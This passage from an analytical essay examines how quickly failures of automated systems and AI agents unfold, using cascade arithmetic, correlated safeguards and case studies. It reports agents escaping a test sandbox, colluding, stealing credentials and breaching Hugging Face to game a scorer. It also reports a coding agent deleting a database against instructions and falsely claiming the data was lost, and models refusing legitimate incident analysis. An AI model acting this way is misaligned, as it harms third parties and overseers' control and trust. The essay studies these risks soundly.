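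Yudkowsky and Soares accept that there may be warning shots but doubt they will be clear. People have largely dismissed laboratory cases in which models lied or tried to escape, partly because the attempts were rare and the situations contrived. A slightly more serious attempt by the next model won't be news. A disaster that everyone noticed would probably involve a system much weaker than a superintelligence, so people could easily learn the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might argue that the world needed better AI as soon as possible to defend against pandemics.

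A commenter on *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern, who calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". The same incident can look like a warning to one person and a minor bug to another. So someone who predicts warning shots needs to say both what would happen and who would change their behaviour because of it.

*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* sets out criteria for warning shots, including that the event must be likely to occur and must come early enough for people to react. It considers pandemics caused by AI, military uses of AI and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and finds it quite plausible that no warning shot will bring an adequate response.

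Disasters sometimes lead people to reduce the risk of another, but not always. COVID-19 killed millions of people, and experts could not rule out a laboratory accident as the cause. Yet research that makes viruses more dangerous was continuing largely unrestricted in August 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares note. By contrast, regulators introduced new curbs on trading after automated trading apparently contributed to the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010. After three astronauts died in the Apollo 1 fire, NASA traced the probable causes and changed its designs. Six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the moon succeeded.

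The successful responses had two advantages. Investigators could work out roughly what had gone wrong, and the remedy let the activity continue. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI companies lack the first advantage, because they usually retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. The remedy Yudkowsky and Soares want is a halt to the development of more powerful AI, which wouldn't let the activity continue. A narrower remedy, such as limiting which computers an agent can reach, would be easier to adopt after a warning, but it might do less to prevent the next failure.

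Whether a response to early failures makes later ones less likely also depends on what it does to the systems that failed. Imagine 100 systems, of which 80 are safe, 15 would act against people before they could win, and 5 would wait until they could. If people catch the 15 and scrap them, 5 of the remaining 85 systems are dangerous, down from 20 of 100. If retraining instead teaches the 15 to wait, all 20 dangerous systems remain and none will give another warning.

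### Slow adoption and resilience

The most detailed case for gradual failure depends much less on the goals of AI systems. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make it in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish between developing new AI methods, building products that use them, and people adopting those products. Each stage has its own speed limits. Because they think benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, they say their argument holds even if progress in methods becomes arbitrarily fast. They expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades.

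Their main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity did little for productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers to gain much from it. Generative AI may also be spreading more slowly than it seems. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used it, but only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours involved it.

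Adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 cases where software is used to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour or outcomes, such as whether they will commit a crime. Most used simple statistical methods that are decades old. A more complex system, built by the company Epic to detect sepsis, did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on doctors having spotted the illness first. Developers of driverless cars have been similarly cautious. The program AlphaZero learned board games within hours by playing against itself, but driverless cars needed more than two decades of trials because each stage had to be safe enough before the next could begin.

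Narayanan and Kapoor think this caution would also filter out dangerous AI systems. Before an organisation trusts a system with important decisions, the system has to do well at less important ones. For example, a robot that stole paperclips when asked to fetch them quickly would never be put in charge of a factory.

A treacherous system would pass through that filter, because it would behave well in every trial. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem. Researchers can inspect a system's internals, and better AI can help them detect deception, though it can also make deception easier. If detection fails, other defences remain, such as giving each system access only to what it needs. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether detection will keep up with deception, and nobody has shown that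 it will or won't.

For the failures that get through, they recommend resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and keep working. The measures include early-warning systems, compulsory incident reporting, stronger defences for infrastructure, and spreading control among many organisations so that one failure can't bring everything down. On the severity curve, early warning shortens the detection lag, while stronger defences limit the harm and can slow its growth. Either could turn an abrupt failure into a gradual one.

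But resilience has to be in place before the failure. Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), considers why governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. They also admit that some measures they favour, such as releasing powerful models for anyone to use, could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

The AI Futures Project replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the boldest users, not the most cautious, determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to buy a prediction tool, but a doctor can open a chatbot during an appointment. The paper cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In a survey of government employees, 51% used AI daily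 or several times a week.

These figures measure how many people use AI, not how much authority they give it. A doctor who asks an AI for a second opinion can ignore the answer. The reply is stronger when applied to AI companies, which face little regulation, adopt their own latest models almost at once, and use them to build the next ones. An agent that works on the computers where its successor is being trained already has consequential access, even if hospitals and factories change nothing.

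*AI is Not Normal Technology* also objects that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but later stop following the pattern of earlier technologies.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is most convincing for hospitals, courts and roads, where errors can do serious harm and regulators are already present. It is weaker for AI companies, and it doesn't cover the armed forces, since the essay excludes military AI. Several of the takeover scenarios depend on AI companies or the armed forces. Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks by April 2025, but they called the rate of adoption a key measure to watch, because regulators might not be able to step in soon enough if it rose sharply.

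### How a fast takeoff could bring slow harm

If harm depends on what AI systems can control, even a very fast takeoff could lead to slow harm. A system might become far better than people at every intellectual task within a month and still be unable to replace a failed electrical transformer. Its chips would need electricity, and people operate the power stations, mine the copper and drive the spare parts to the site. A system that killed those people, or turned them against it, would soon stop running.

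How long it depended on them would be determined mostly by how fast it could build machines to replace them. Suppose it needs a billion robots to do all the work it relies on, and the world has a million. That is about ten doublings:

| Time for the number of robots to double | Time until the system no longer needs human labour |
|---|---|
| One year | 10 years |
| Three months | 2.5 years |
| One month | 10 months |

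The AI Futures Project accepts that robots and factories are harder to change than software, but it expects AI to help overcome the engineering and bureaucratic obstacles. The race ending of AI 2027 includes such a build-up of robots and factories. Besides labour, new factories need land, materials and energy, and a shortage of any of these could lengthen the doubling time as the number of robots grew.

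People's experience during the build-up would depend on the system's strategy. It might treat them well until the last robot was ready, and the harm would then come late but suddenly. Or it might gradually take more of the world's energy, land and income while paying people enough to keep them working. Harm would then grow over years, even though the leap in capability had taken only a month.

In either case, people could lose control long before they suffered most of the harm. While the system still needed them, they could in principle cut off its power or refuse to build its robots. But they would have to recognise the danger, agree to act and accept losing everything else that relied on the same power stations. If the system had persuaded enough of them that it was harmless, its dependence on human labour would give them very little control over it.

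An AI system's dependence on people also wouldn't protect them if the system didn't understand that dependence or didn't care about surviving. Such a system could release a dangerous virus or shut down the electricity grid that it ran on. The system itself would not survive, but most of the harm to people could still come within days or weeks.

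## How quickly do faults spread through automated systems?

A treacherous turn requires an AI system whose best strategy changes as it grows more capable. Automated systems with no goals of their own have also failed within minutes. Those failures were abrupt by the test H < D + R, because the faults did most of their damage before anyone could step in.

### Tight coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known account of such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He sorted systems by how tightly their parts are coupled and how complex their interactions are.

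In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last automatically and can't be delayed, and there is little spare capacity to absorb a fault. A power grid is tightly coupled because supply has to match demand from one second to the next. A university is loosely coupled, since a class can be postponed for a week if the lecturer falls ill.

Interactions are complex when people can't easily foresee how one part will affect another. On an assembly line, a stoppage affects the next station, and the reason is easy to see. In a nuclear plant, parts that look separate may share a pipe, a power supply or a sensor, so a failure in one can unexpectedly affect another.

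Three Mile Island had both properties. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, and a relief valve opened and then stuck, letting coolant pour out of the reactor. A light in the control room went off when the valve received the signal to close, whether or not it had closed. The operators concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. They took more than two hours to find the open valve, and about half the core melted.

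On the severity curve, tight coupling shortens H, the time the harm takes to arrive. Complex interaction lengthens D and R, because people have to work out what is happening before they can stop it. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because he thought they followed from the structure of the system, however careful its operators were. He also doubted that better management could prevent them, since complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled ones leave no time for that and need strict procedures. Extra safety devices can also make matters worse by adding interactions that nobody foresaw.

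Researchers who studied American aircraft carriers and air traffic control were more optimistic than Perrow. They found organisations that ran complex, tightly coupled systems for years with few serious accidents, by training constantly and letting junior staff halt an operation. Perrow's two properties, complexity and tight coupling, also have no units of measurement, so they can suggest where to look for abrupt failures but not how often to expect them.

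### When one failure triggers another

A simple rule describes how far a fault spreads. Suppose each failure triggers m others on average. (Epidemiologists usually write this number as R, but that letter already stands for response time.) One initial failure triggers m more, those trigger m², and so on, so the expected total is

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − m), if m is below 1.

The expected total is 2 when m is 0.5, 10 when m is 0.9 and 100 when m is 0.99. Raising m from 0.50 to 0.55 adds only 0.2, but raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the total from 10 to 20. A company could therefore keep adding connections between its systems for years with little effect on the size of its accidents, and then see the accidents grow quickly.

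Outcomes also vary widely around the average. If the number of failures each failure directly triggers follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for independent chance events) with m at 0.9, about 41% of initial faults trigger nothing, and roughly one in 60 leads to more than 100 failures.

When m is above 1, the sum has no finite value, and a fault can run through the whole system. It doesn't always, because the first few failures may trigger no others. At m = 1.5, about 42% of faults die out this way. Operators could watch several faults die out and conclude that the system was safe, although the next one might take all of it down.

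The rule gives the size of a cascade but not its speed, which depends on how long each failure takes to trigger the next. If every failure triggers two others, the twentieth round contains about a million failures. Reaching that round takes nearly three weeks if each round lasts a day, and 20 seconds if each lasts a second. A few minutes' delay in responding can therefore make no difference to the slower cascade but allow the faster one to pass a million failures.

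In real systems, m changes as a fault spreads. It falls as the fault runs out of new targets, and it rises if each failure puts more strain on the parts still working. In the cascade Christiano imagines in Part II of *What failure looks like*, failing AI systems make the original crisis worse, so m could start below 1 and end above it.

### Shared causes

Many systems can also fail together without affecting one another, because they share a cause. Such correlated failures can defeat safeguards that look very reliable in theory.

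Suppose a company has five safeguards and an accident happens only if all five fail. Each fails 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all five fail together 0.1⁵ of the time, or once in 100,000. If there is also a 1% chance of an event that disables all five at once, such as a flaw in software they all use, the chance of an accident rises to about 1%, a thousand times higher. A sixth safeguard that depends on the same software would barely change that figure, but halving the chance of the shared flaw would nearly halve the risk.

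Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply this reasoning to techniques for making AI systems safe. They took seven techniques and seven conditions under which a technique might fail, and judged which conditions threaten which techniques. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit current methods for training language models:

- **Human feedback.** People rate a model's answers, and training favours the answers they prefer.
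- **AI feedback.** Another model does the rating, following written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training.** A less capable supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will generalise beyond its supervisor's mistakes.

According to Dung and Mai, five of the seven conditions threaten all three layers of protection. For example, all three could fail if a model learned early in training to pretend to share its makers' goals, or if judging an answer turned out to be no easier than producing one. A developer that combined all three would have much less protection than three independent layers would provide.

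Some pairs of safety techniques share fewer failure conditions. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, then alter them. Debate could fail if the debaters colluded, which doesn't matter for representation engineering. An early habit of deception threatens representation engineering more than debate. In Dung and Mai's table, the only condition that clearly threatens both is a model generalising from its safety training in a dangerous way. That condition threatens six of the seven techniques.

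Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and its details are unreliable. In their table, a technique called iterated amplification has no weakness to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. A shared weakness also doesn't mean that two techniques would always fail together, so the 1% in the example above can't be derived from the table. They also leave out monitoring and safety tests, which might fail for different reasons. The analysis is still a good reason not to multiply failure rates as if the failures were independent.

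Language models themselves provide better evidence of correlation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. On a second set, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

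Buying models from different companies gives only limited protection against shared errors. On the first set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 2 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, other things being equal. They did so about 14 points more often if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. The two effects were closer in size on the second set. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

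Some of this agreement between models' wrong answers may come from the questions. If the answer key is wrong, good models will all be marked wrong for the same correct answer, and some wrong answers are tempting to everyone. But a tempting wrong answer is still a shared cause of error, and shared errors matter wherever one model checks another. In a hypothetical example, a model gets 10% of its tasks wrong, and a second model approves an error only if it makes the same one. If the second model is independently wrong on 10% of tasks, and the two make the same error a third of the time when both are wrong, an error is approved in one task in 300. If the second model instead fails half of the tasks that the first one fails, and they make the same error in 60% of those cases, an error is approved in about one task in 33.

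Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring by 20 employers, each of which interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If the employers ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some agreement is desirable, since a weak applicant should do badly everywhere, but an error that the models shared would deprive a good applicant of most of the 20 chances.

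### Five failures

Investigators have documented several fast failures of automated systems in detail. None of the five below involved AI agents.

| Case | Trigger | Time to peak | Detection | What stopped it | Recovery | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer worm, January 2003 | A program that exploited a known flaw in database software | About 3 minutes to its full scanning rate | Within an hour at many sites | It ran short of bandwidth and targets | Filters cut the traffic over the following hours | Cancelled flights and failed cash machines; no reliable total |
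| Flash crash, May 2010 | A large automated sale in a nervous market | 13 minutes in the futures market | Automatic | A five-second pause in trading | Most prices within about half an hour | Mostly reversed the same day |
| Knight Capital, August 2012 | Old code left on one of eight servers | 45 minutes | At the market's opening; staff had overlooked earlier emails | Staff stopped the orders | Emergency funding within days; a merger within a year | Over $460 million |
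| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | A faulty file sent to millions of computers | 78 minutes | Within those 78 minutes | The company withdrew the file | About ten days for nearly all machines | Perhaps $5.4 billion for the largest American companies |
| Iberian blackout, April 2025 | Rising voltage that disconnected power plants | 27 seconds from the first large disconnection | Operators were already watching the voltage | Nothing within Spain and Portugal | About 15 hours for the Spanish transmission grid | Estimates from under €400 million to €1.6 billion |

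The Slammer worm is the closest match to the spreading rule. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. Growing from one infected machine to 75,000 takes about 16 doublings, or a little over two minutes at that pace. The earlier Code Red worm doubled every 37 minutes and would have needed ten hours for the same growth.

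Slammer spread faster than Code Red because of a small change in design. Code Red had to contact each computer and wait for a reply before infecting it. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) explains that Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet that needed no reply, so an infected machine could send packets as fast as its connection allowed. The fastest machine observed sent 26,000 a second. The worm's traffic soon clogged the network and began to slow its spread.

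Many sites were blocking the worm's traffic within an hour. This relieved the congestion but did nothing to limit infections, because the worm had already reached almost every vulnerable computer. Moore and colleagues concluded that only automatic defences could respond in time. They also thought people had been lucky, because Slammer carried no destructive payload and used a channel that few critical services needed, so administrators could safely block it. If it had used the same channel as web pages, blocking it might have done more harm than the worm. Microsoft had also released a patch months earlier, and computers that had it were immune.

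The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 spread through a different kind of loop. Just after 12:32, the voltage on Spain's transmission lines was rising. At 12:32:57 a protection system disconnected a transformer near Granada, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. Plants near Badajoz supplying another 727 megawatts disconnected 19 seconds later, and 928 megawatts more followed within about two seconds. These figures come from the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

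Generators help control voltage by absorbing what engineers call reactive power, so each disconnection raised the voltage for the plants that remained. At the higher voltage, more plants reached the point where their protection devices disconnected them, so m was rising. Every device that worked as intended protected its own plant but made the grid as a whole less stable. Some devices also disconnected their plants sooner than the rules allowed.

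Spain had equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but about 42% of the equipment's capacity was not connected at 12:32, and operators had to switch it on by hand. The automatic defences activated, but Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that they were designed mainly for a shortage of generation, which lowers the frequency of the current, and could not stop a cascade of rising voltage. Automatic safeguards act fast enough to stop a failure like this, but only if their designers planned for that kind of failure.

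The grid had collapsed by 12:33:24. Protection devices had cut the main lines to France three seconds earlier, according to the first chronology, from ENTSO-E (2025), and the rest of Europe kept its power. Spain's transmission grid was working again at about four the next morning, and customers had 99.95% of their power back by seven, according to the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025).

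Estimates of the blackout's cost depend on what they count. CaixaBank Research's *The economic impact of the blackout in detail* puts the loss to Spain's economy at under €400 million, based on card payments and cash withdrawals, which showed that people made up over half of the missed spending within two days. It assumed no loss outside household consumption. Catalan News' *Spain estimates blackout losses at up to €800m* (2025) reports the Spanish government's preliminary upper limit of €800 million. The business lobby CEOE estimated €1.6 billion, noting damage to industrial ovens and slow restarts at refineries, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

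**The flash crash** of 6 May 2010 shows how an automatic pause can break a loop. That day, an investment firm set a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, contracts that track the American stock market. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes how the program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-speed traders first bought the contracts, then started selling them, often to one another.

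This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 9% of that number, or 900, in the next. If high-speed traders then pass the same contracts around until volume reaches 30,000, the program sells 2,700, even though no new buyer has appeared.

After 13 minutes, the exchange's computers halted trading in the E-Mini for five seconds because they detected orders that could have set off a chain of further sales, according to testimony by the American futures regulator, the CFTC. Buyers came back during the pause, and prices stabilised when trading resumed, according to official findings quoted in Mother Jones' *What caused flash crash* (2010). FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program that had started the trouble went on selling for almost six more minutes while the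 market rose. The pause worked even though the program was still selling, because it gave buyers time to return.

It covered only one market, though, and a second shortage of buyers was beginning in individual shares at about the same time. The official account of the causes is also incomplete. In 2010 regulators found no market manipulation, but American prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing orders he meant to cancel.

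In late July 2012, the American stockbroker **Knight Capital** installed new software on its order-routing servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. The new software reused a setting that still switched on an old program on the eighth server, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. That program no longer registered when an order had been filled, and no automatic pause stopped it, so it kept trading. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the American stock market regulator, records that 212 customer orders led to four million trades in 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

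Signs of the fault appeared early, but staff struggled to diagnose it. An internal system had sent them 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the limit wasn't linked to any automatic control, and the account mixed trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from. In one attempted repair, staff made things worse by removing the new software from the seven healthy servers, which set the old program running on those as well. This is a small-scale example of Perrow's complex interaction, with operators acting sensibly on a mistaken understanding of the system.

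**CrowdStrike**, a security company, caused the largest of the five failures on 19 July 2024, when it sent a routine update to Windows computers running its software. The update made the software look for 21 inputs when it had only 20, which crashed the computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines failed. They failed together because they had all received the same file. No machine infected another, so m was zero.

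CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet downloaded it. Many of the others crashed each time they started and couldn't stay online long enough to receive a correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time, either in person or by guiding someone else through the process. The insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft.

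Sending the update to a few computers first would have limited the damage. If 1% of those 8.5 million machines had received it an hour before the rest, 85,000 would have crashed and somebody would almost certainly have noticed. CrowdStrike later adopted staged releases, which leave time between the first failure and the others but slow protection when an update is urgent.

### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

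Thousands of agents can run on a single model, so a company that updates the model changes all of them at once. CrowdStrike's error affected so many computers for the same reason, and an AI company can use the same remedy of moving a small share of its users to a new version first. But this staged release has to last much longer to catch the fault, because an agent with slightly worse judgement may look normal for weeks, while a crashed computer is obvious within seconds.

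AI agents can't copy themselves the way Slammer did. A one-terabyte model, an invented but plausible size, takes over two hours to cross a one-gigabit connection, and the computer at the other end needs specialised chips to run it. But agents have quicker ways to spread. One agent can send another a few lines of text, as agents did during the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. An agent can also break into a computer and control it remotely, without moving its own model there. In those cases the company that hosts the model can cut off every copy centrally, which nobody could do to Slammer. It can't do so if someone runs a stolen or freely available model on their own machines.

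Slammer also exploited one flaw in one way, so it couldn't infect a patched computer. An agent that finds one route closed can look for another, so m for agents may rise again after defenders have lowered it. But an agent usually takes seconds or minutes over each step, far longer than Slammer needed to send a packet. Defenders can also add delays, for instance by requiring a person to approve any action that affects another company's systems.

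None of the five faults involved a system that resisted being stopped. No program in the market acted to get around the five-second pause, and Knight's runaway program stopped for good when staff stopped it. A scheming system might behave differently, so these cases are mainly evidence about accidents. They also ended well because people still knew how to run things without the failed system. In Spain, engineers restarted the grid with electricity from France and Morocco and from hydroelectric plants that can start without outside power, though several attempts failed. A society that had handed such work to AI, like the ambulance service in the earlier example, would take much longer to recover.

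Shared models also make the spreading rule less reliable. A company might have 1,000 agents, each of which can send instructions to 20 others and obeys 3% of harmful instructions. Then m is 20 × 0.03, or 0.6, and a harmful instruction should affect about 2.5 agents on average. But if the agents are identical copies, they might all obey the same 3% of harmful instructions and all reject the rest. Tests would still find a 3% failure rate, and m would still average 0.6, but three in every 100 harmful instructions would spread to all 1,000 agents, and the average number affected would be about 31.

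## How fast have real failures of AI agents unfolded?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nearly all of the agents were copies of one OpenAI model. They shared stolen passwords and assigned one another tasks.

OpenAI's technical report gives the fullest account of its side. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied the agents' messages and reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion from the agents' logs, which it retrieved from an outside machine the agents had used as a base and compared with its own logs. All times below are in UTC.

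OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI systems can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but agents discussed tasks with one another. Many of the 898 tasks may be impossible, since 198 of them have never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

### Two months of precursors

The agents began contacting one another before the attack. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it didn't have, so it left a note asking for it on a server that supplied software to all the agents. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet without permission, and on 26 June they gained administrator access to the server.

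A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. The agents carried on for another week, until their traffic brought the server down late on 4 July. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the route the agents had used and resumed its security tests on 7 July.

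The repair failed 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online at 01:16 on 6 July. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, when the tests had been running again for at most a day.

The attack took days, but the tendency behind it developed over weeks as the model was trained. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the start of training to 11 June, based on a talk by OpenAI. OpenAI trained this internal research model to be highly persistent and never meant to release it. OpenAI later found that some agents had earned rewards in training by probing parts of their environment they weren't supposed to use, and that this behaviour became more common as one of the training runs went on.

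### Five days in July

| Time (UTC) | Event | Hours since the main message board opened |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, about 23:00 | One agent opens the main message board | 0 |
| 9 July, about 02:00 | 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages | 3 |
| 9 July, about 05:00 | 76 agents have posted 1,953 messages | 6 |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent shares working Hugging Face credentials that it found in public | 35 |
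| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain the first secrets from Hugging Face's servers | 54 |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their own commands on those servers | 65 |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | A large share of the agents stop at the same moment | 75 |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last action that Hugging Face recovered | 111 |

The group grew from one agent to 53 in three hours, doubling about every half hour, but added only 23 more in the next three hours. Many more joined after OpenAI launched new batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, and the total reached about 1,200 by 13 July. After the first few hours, the group's growth seems to have depended largely on how quickly OpenAI supplied new agents. In total, the agents sent over 70,000 messages and files.

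The agents were trying to pass their test, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, including the impossible ones. But they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer they hadn't reached legitimately. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

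Early on 11 July, about a fifth of the active agents were working on the attack on Hugging Face. After one of them showed it could extract files, the share rose above 90% of the 533 agents active in that period. Their written reasoning shows they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating and were generally inclined to help other agents.

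Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, 44% of which took place on 11 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a technology company's summary of the findings. The agents went from running code on one machine to controlling several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended these agents' runs, but don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

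### Who knew, and when

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First secrets taken from Hugging Face | Last recovered action | 58 hours |
| Last recovered action | Hugging Face's public disclosure, 16 July | About 3 days |
| Agents back on the internet, 8 July | OpenAI's next alert, 19 July at 12:03 | 11.5 days |
| That alert | OpenAI begins stopping the tests, 19 July at 17:37 | 5.5 hours |
| First secrets taken from Hugging Face | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, 20 July | About 9 days |
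| First alarm about the agents' activity, 27 June | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, 20 July | 23 days |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a monitoring system that uses AI to sort security alerts. Several of the company's tools had produced warnings during the attack, but noze notes that nobody connected them in time.

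Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models refused much of the work because their safety rules didn't distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The staff then switched to an open model on their own computers and finished in hours what they said would usually take days.

OpenAI discovered its role in the attack almost by accident. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI to agents that had broken into its own research systems. While investigating, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to the attack. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

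OpenAI had warnings well before the attack but took weeks to understand them, so the length of the detection lag depends on whether it ends when staff first noticed the agents' behavior or when OpenAI understood its significance. One OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet around 26 May, almost as soon as it happened. But in early July, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents still didn't see the significance of the agents' messages. OpenAI estimates that its new system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That was enough time to prevent the breach if the team had acted, which it hadn't done on 27 June.

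The failure was abrupt for OpenAI by the test H < D + R. The company took about 12 days from the agents' return to the internet to recognise the problem and start containing it, and the attack lasted less than six days. The exact H is unknown, because the harm might have kept growing if so many agents hadn't stopped on 12 July.

### The damage

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, took credentials for several of its internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's findings, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appear to relate to security tests. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, public datasets or published software.

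*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents broke into four accounts on four services. OpenAI found nothing elsewhere as serious as the Hugging Face intrusion.

The main costs were probably staff time, rebuilding servers and replacing credentials. They almost certainly totaled far less than $1.4 billion, the threshold below which Stix and colleagues classify a failure as a deviation rather than a loss of control.

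OpenAI's own systems had a separate failure. On 13 July, agents regained administrator access to the software server, but OpenAI received no alert about it until six days later, at 12:03 on 19 July. Much of the damage happened after the alert. By 14:43, agents had read 956 stored secrets, and by 15:59 they had full control of one of the underlying machines. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, three minutes after an agent solved its task in the way OpenAI intended.

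### Other failures of AI agents

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying it out and had told it to change nothing. The agent then told him he couldn't recover the data. He recovered it anyway, but a user who believed the agent might have lost the data for good. A false report from an agent can therefore lengthen the response time as well as the detection lag.

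Anthropic has had failures similar to OpenAI's. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports that Claude models breached the three organizations in misconfigured tests dating back to April.

| Case | Onset | Duration | Detection lag | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's coding agent | July 2025 | Moments | Short; the user was working with the agent | A deleted database, later restored |
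| Anthropic's three breaches | From April 2026 | Unclear | Less than four months for the earliest | Three organisations breached; a malicious software package ran on 15 systems |
| OpenAI's software server | 26 June 2026 | 9 days | First alarm within about a day; full recognition after 9 days | An internal service down for about a day |
| Hugging Face | 8 July 2026 | Less than 6 days | About 12 days for OpenAI | Stolen credentials, private code and five customer datasets |
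| OpenAI's research systems | 13 July 2026 | 6 days | 6 days | 956 secrets read; no effect on customer data |

The harm was limited in all five cases, and in several it came quickly once an agent had the access it needed. Detection was less consistent. Lemkin could see the damage because he was using the database himself. OpenAI was running many agents with nobody following each one, and they did their worst damage to another company's systems, where OpenAI couldn't easily see it.

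### Why the harm stayed small

This is partly because the agents were trying to get information about a test, and damaging Hugging Face would not have helped. One of the leading agents was looking for a connection between Hugging Face's network and the test, and seems to have given up on the network when it found no sign of one. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's investigation, told Forlini that whenever the agent issued a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it used a setting that only simulates the result. Most of the 17,600 actions also failed.

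Luck also helped. The agents had been running commands on Hugging Face's servers for just over nine hours when many of them stopped. If they had kept going, they would have had another day and a half before Hugging Face locked them out.

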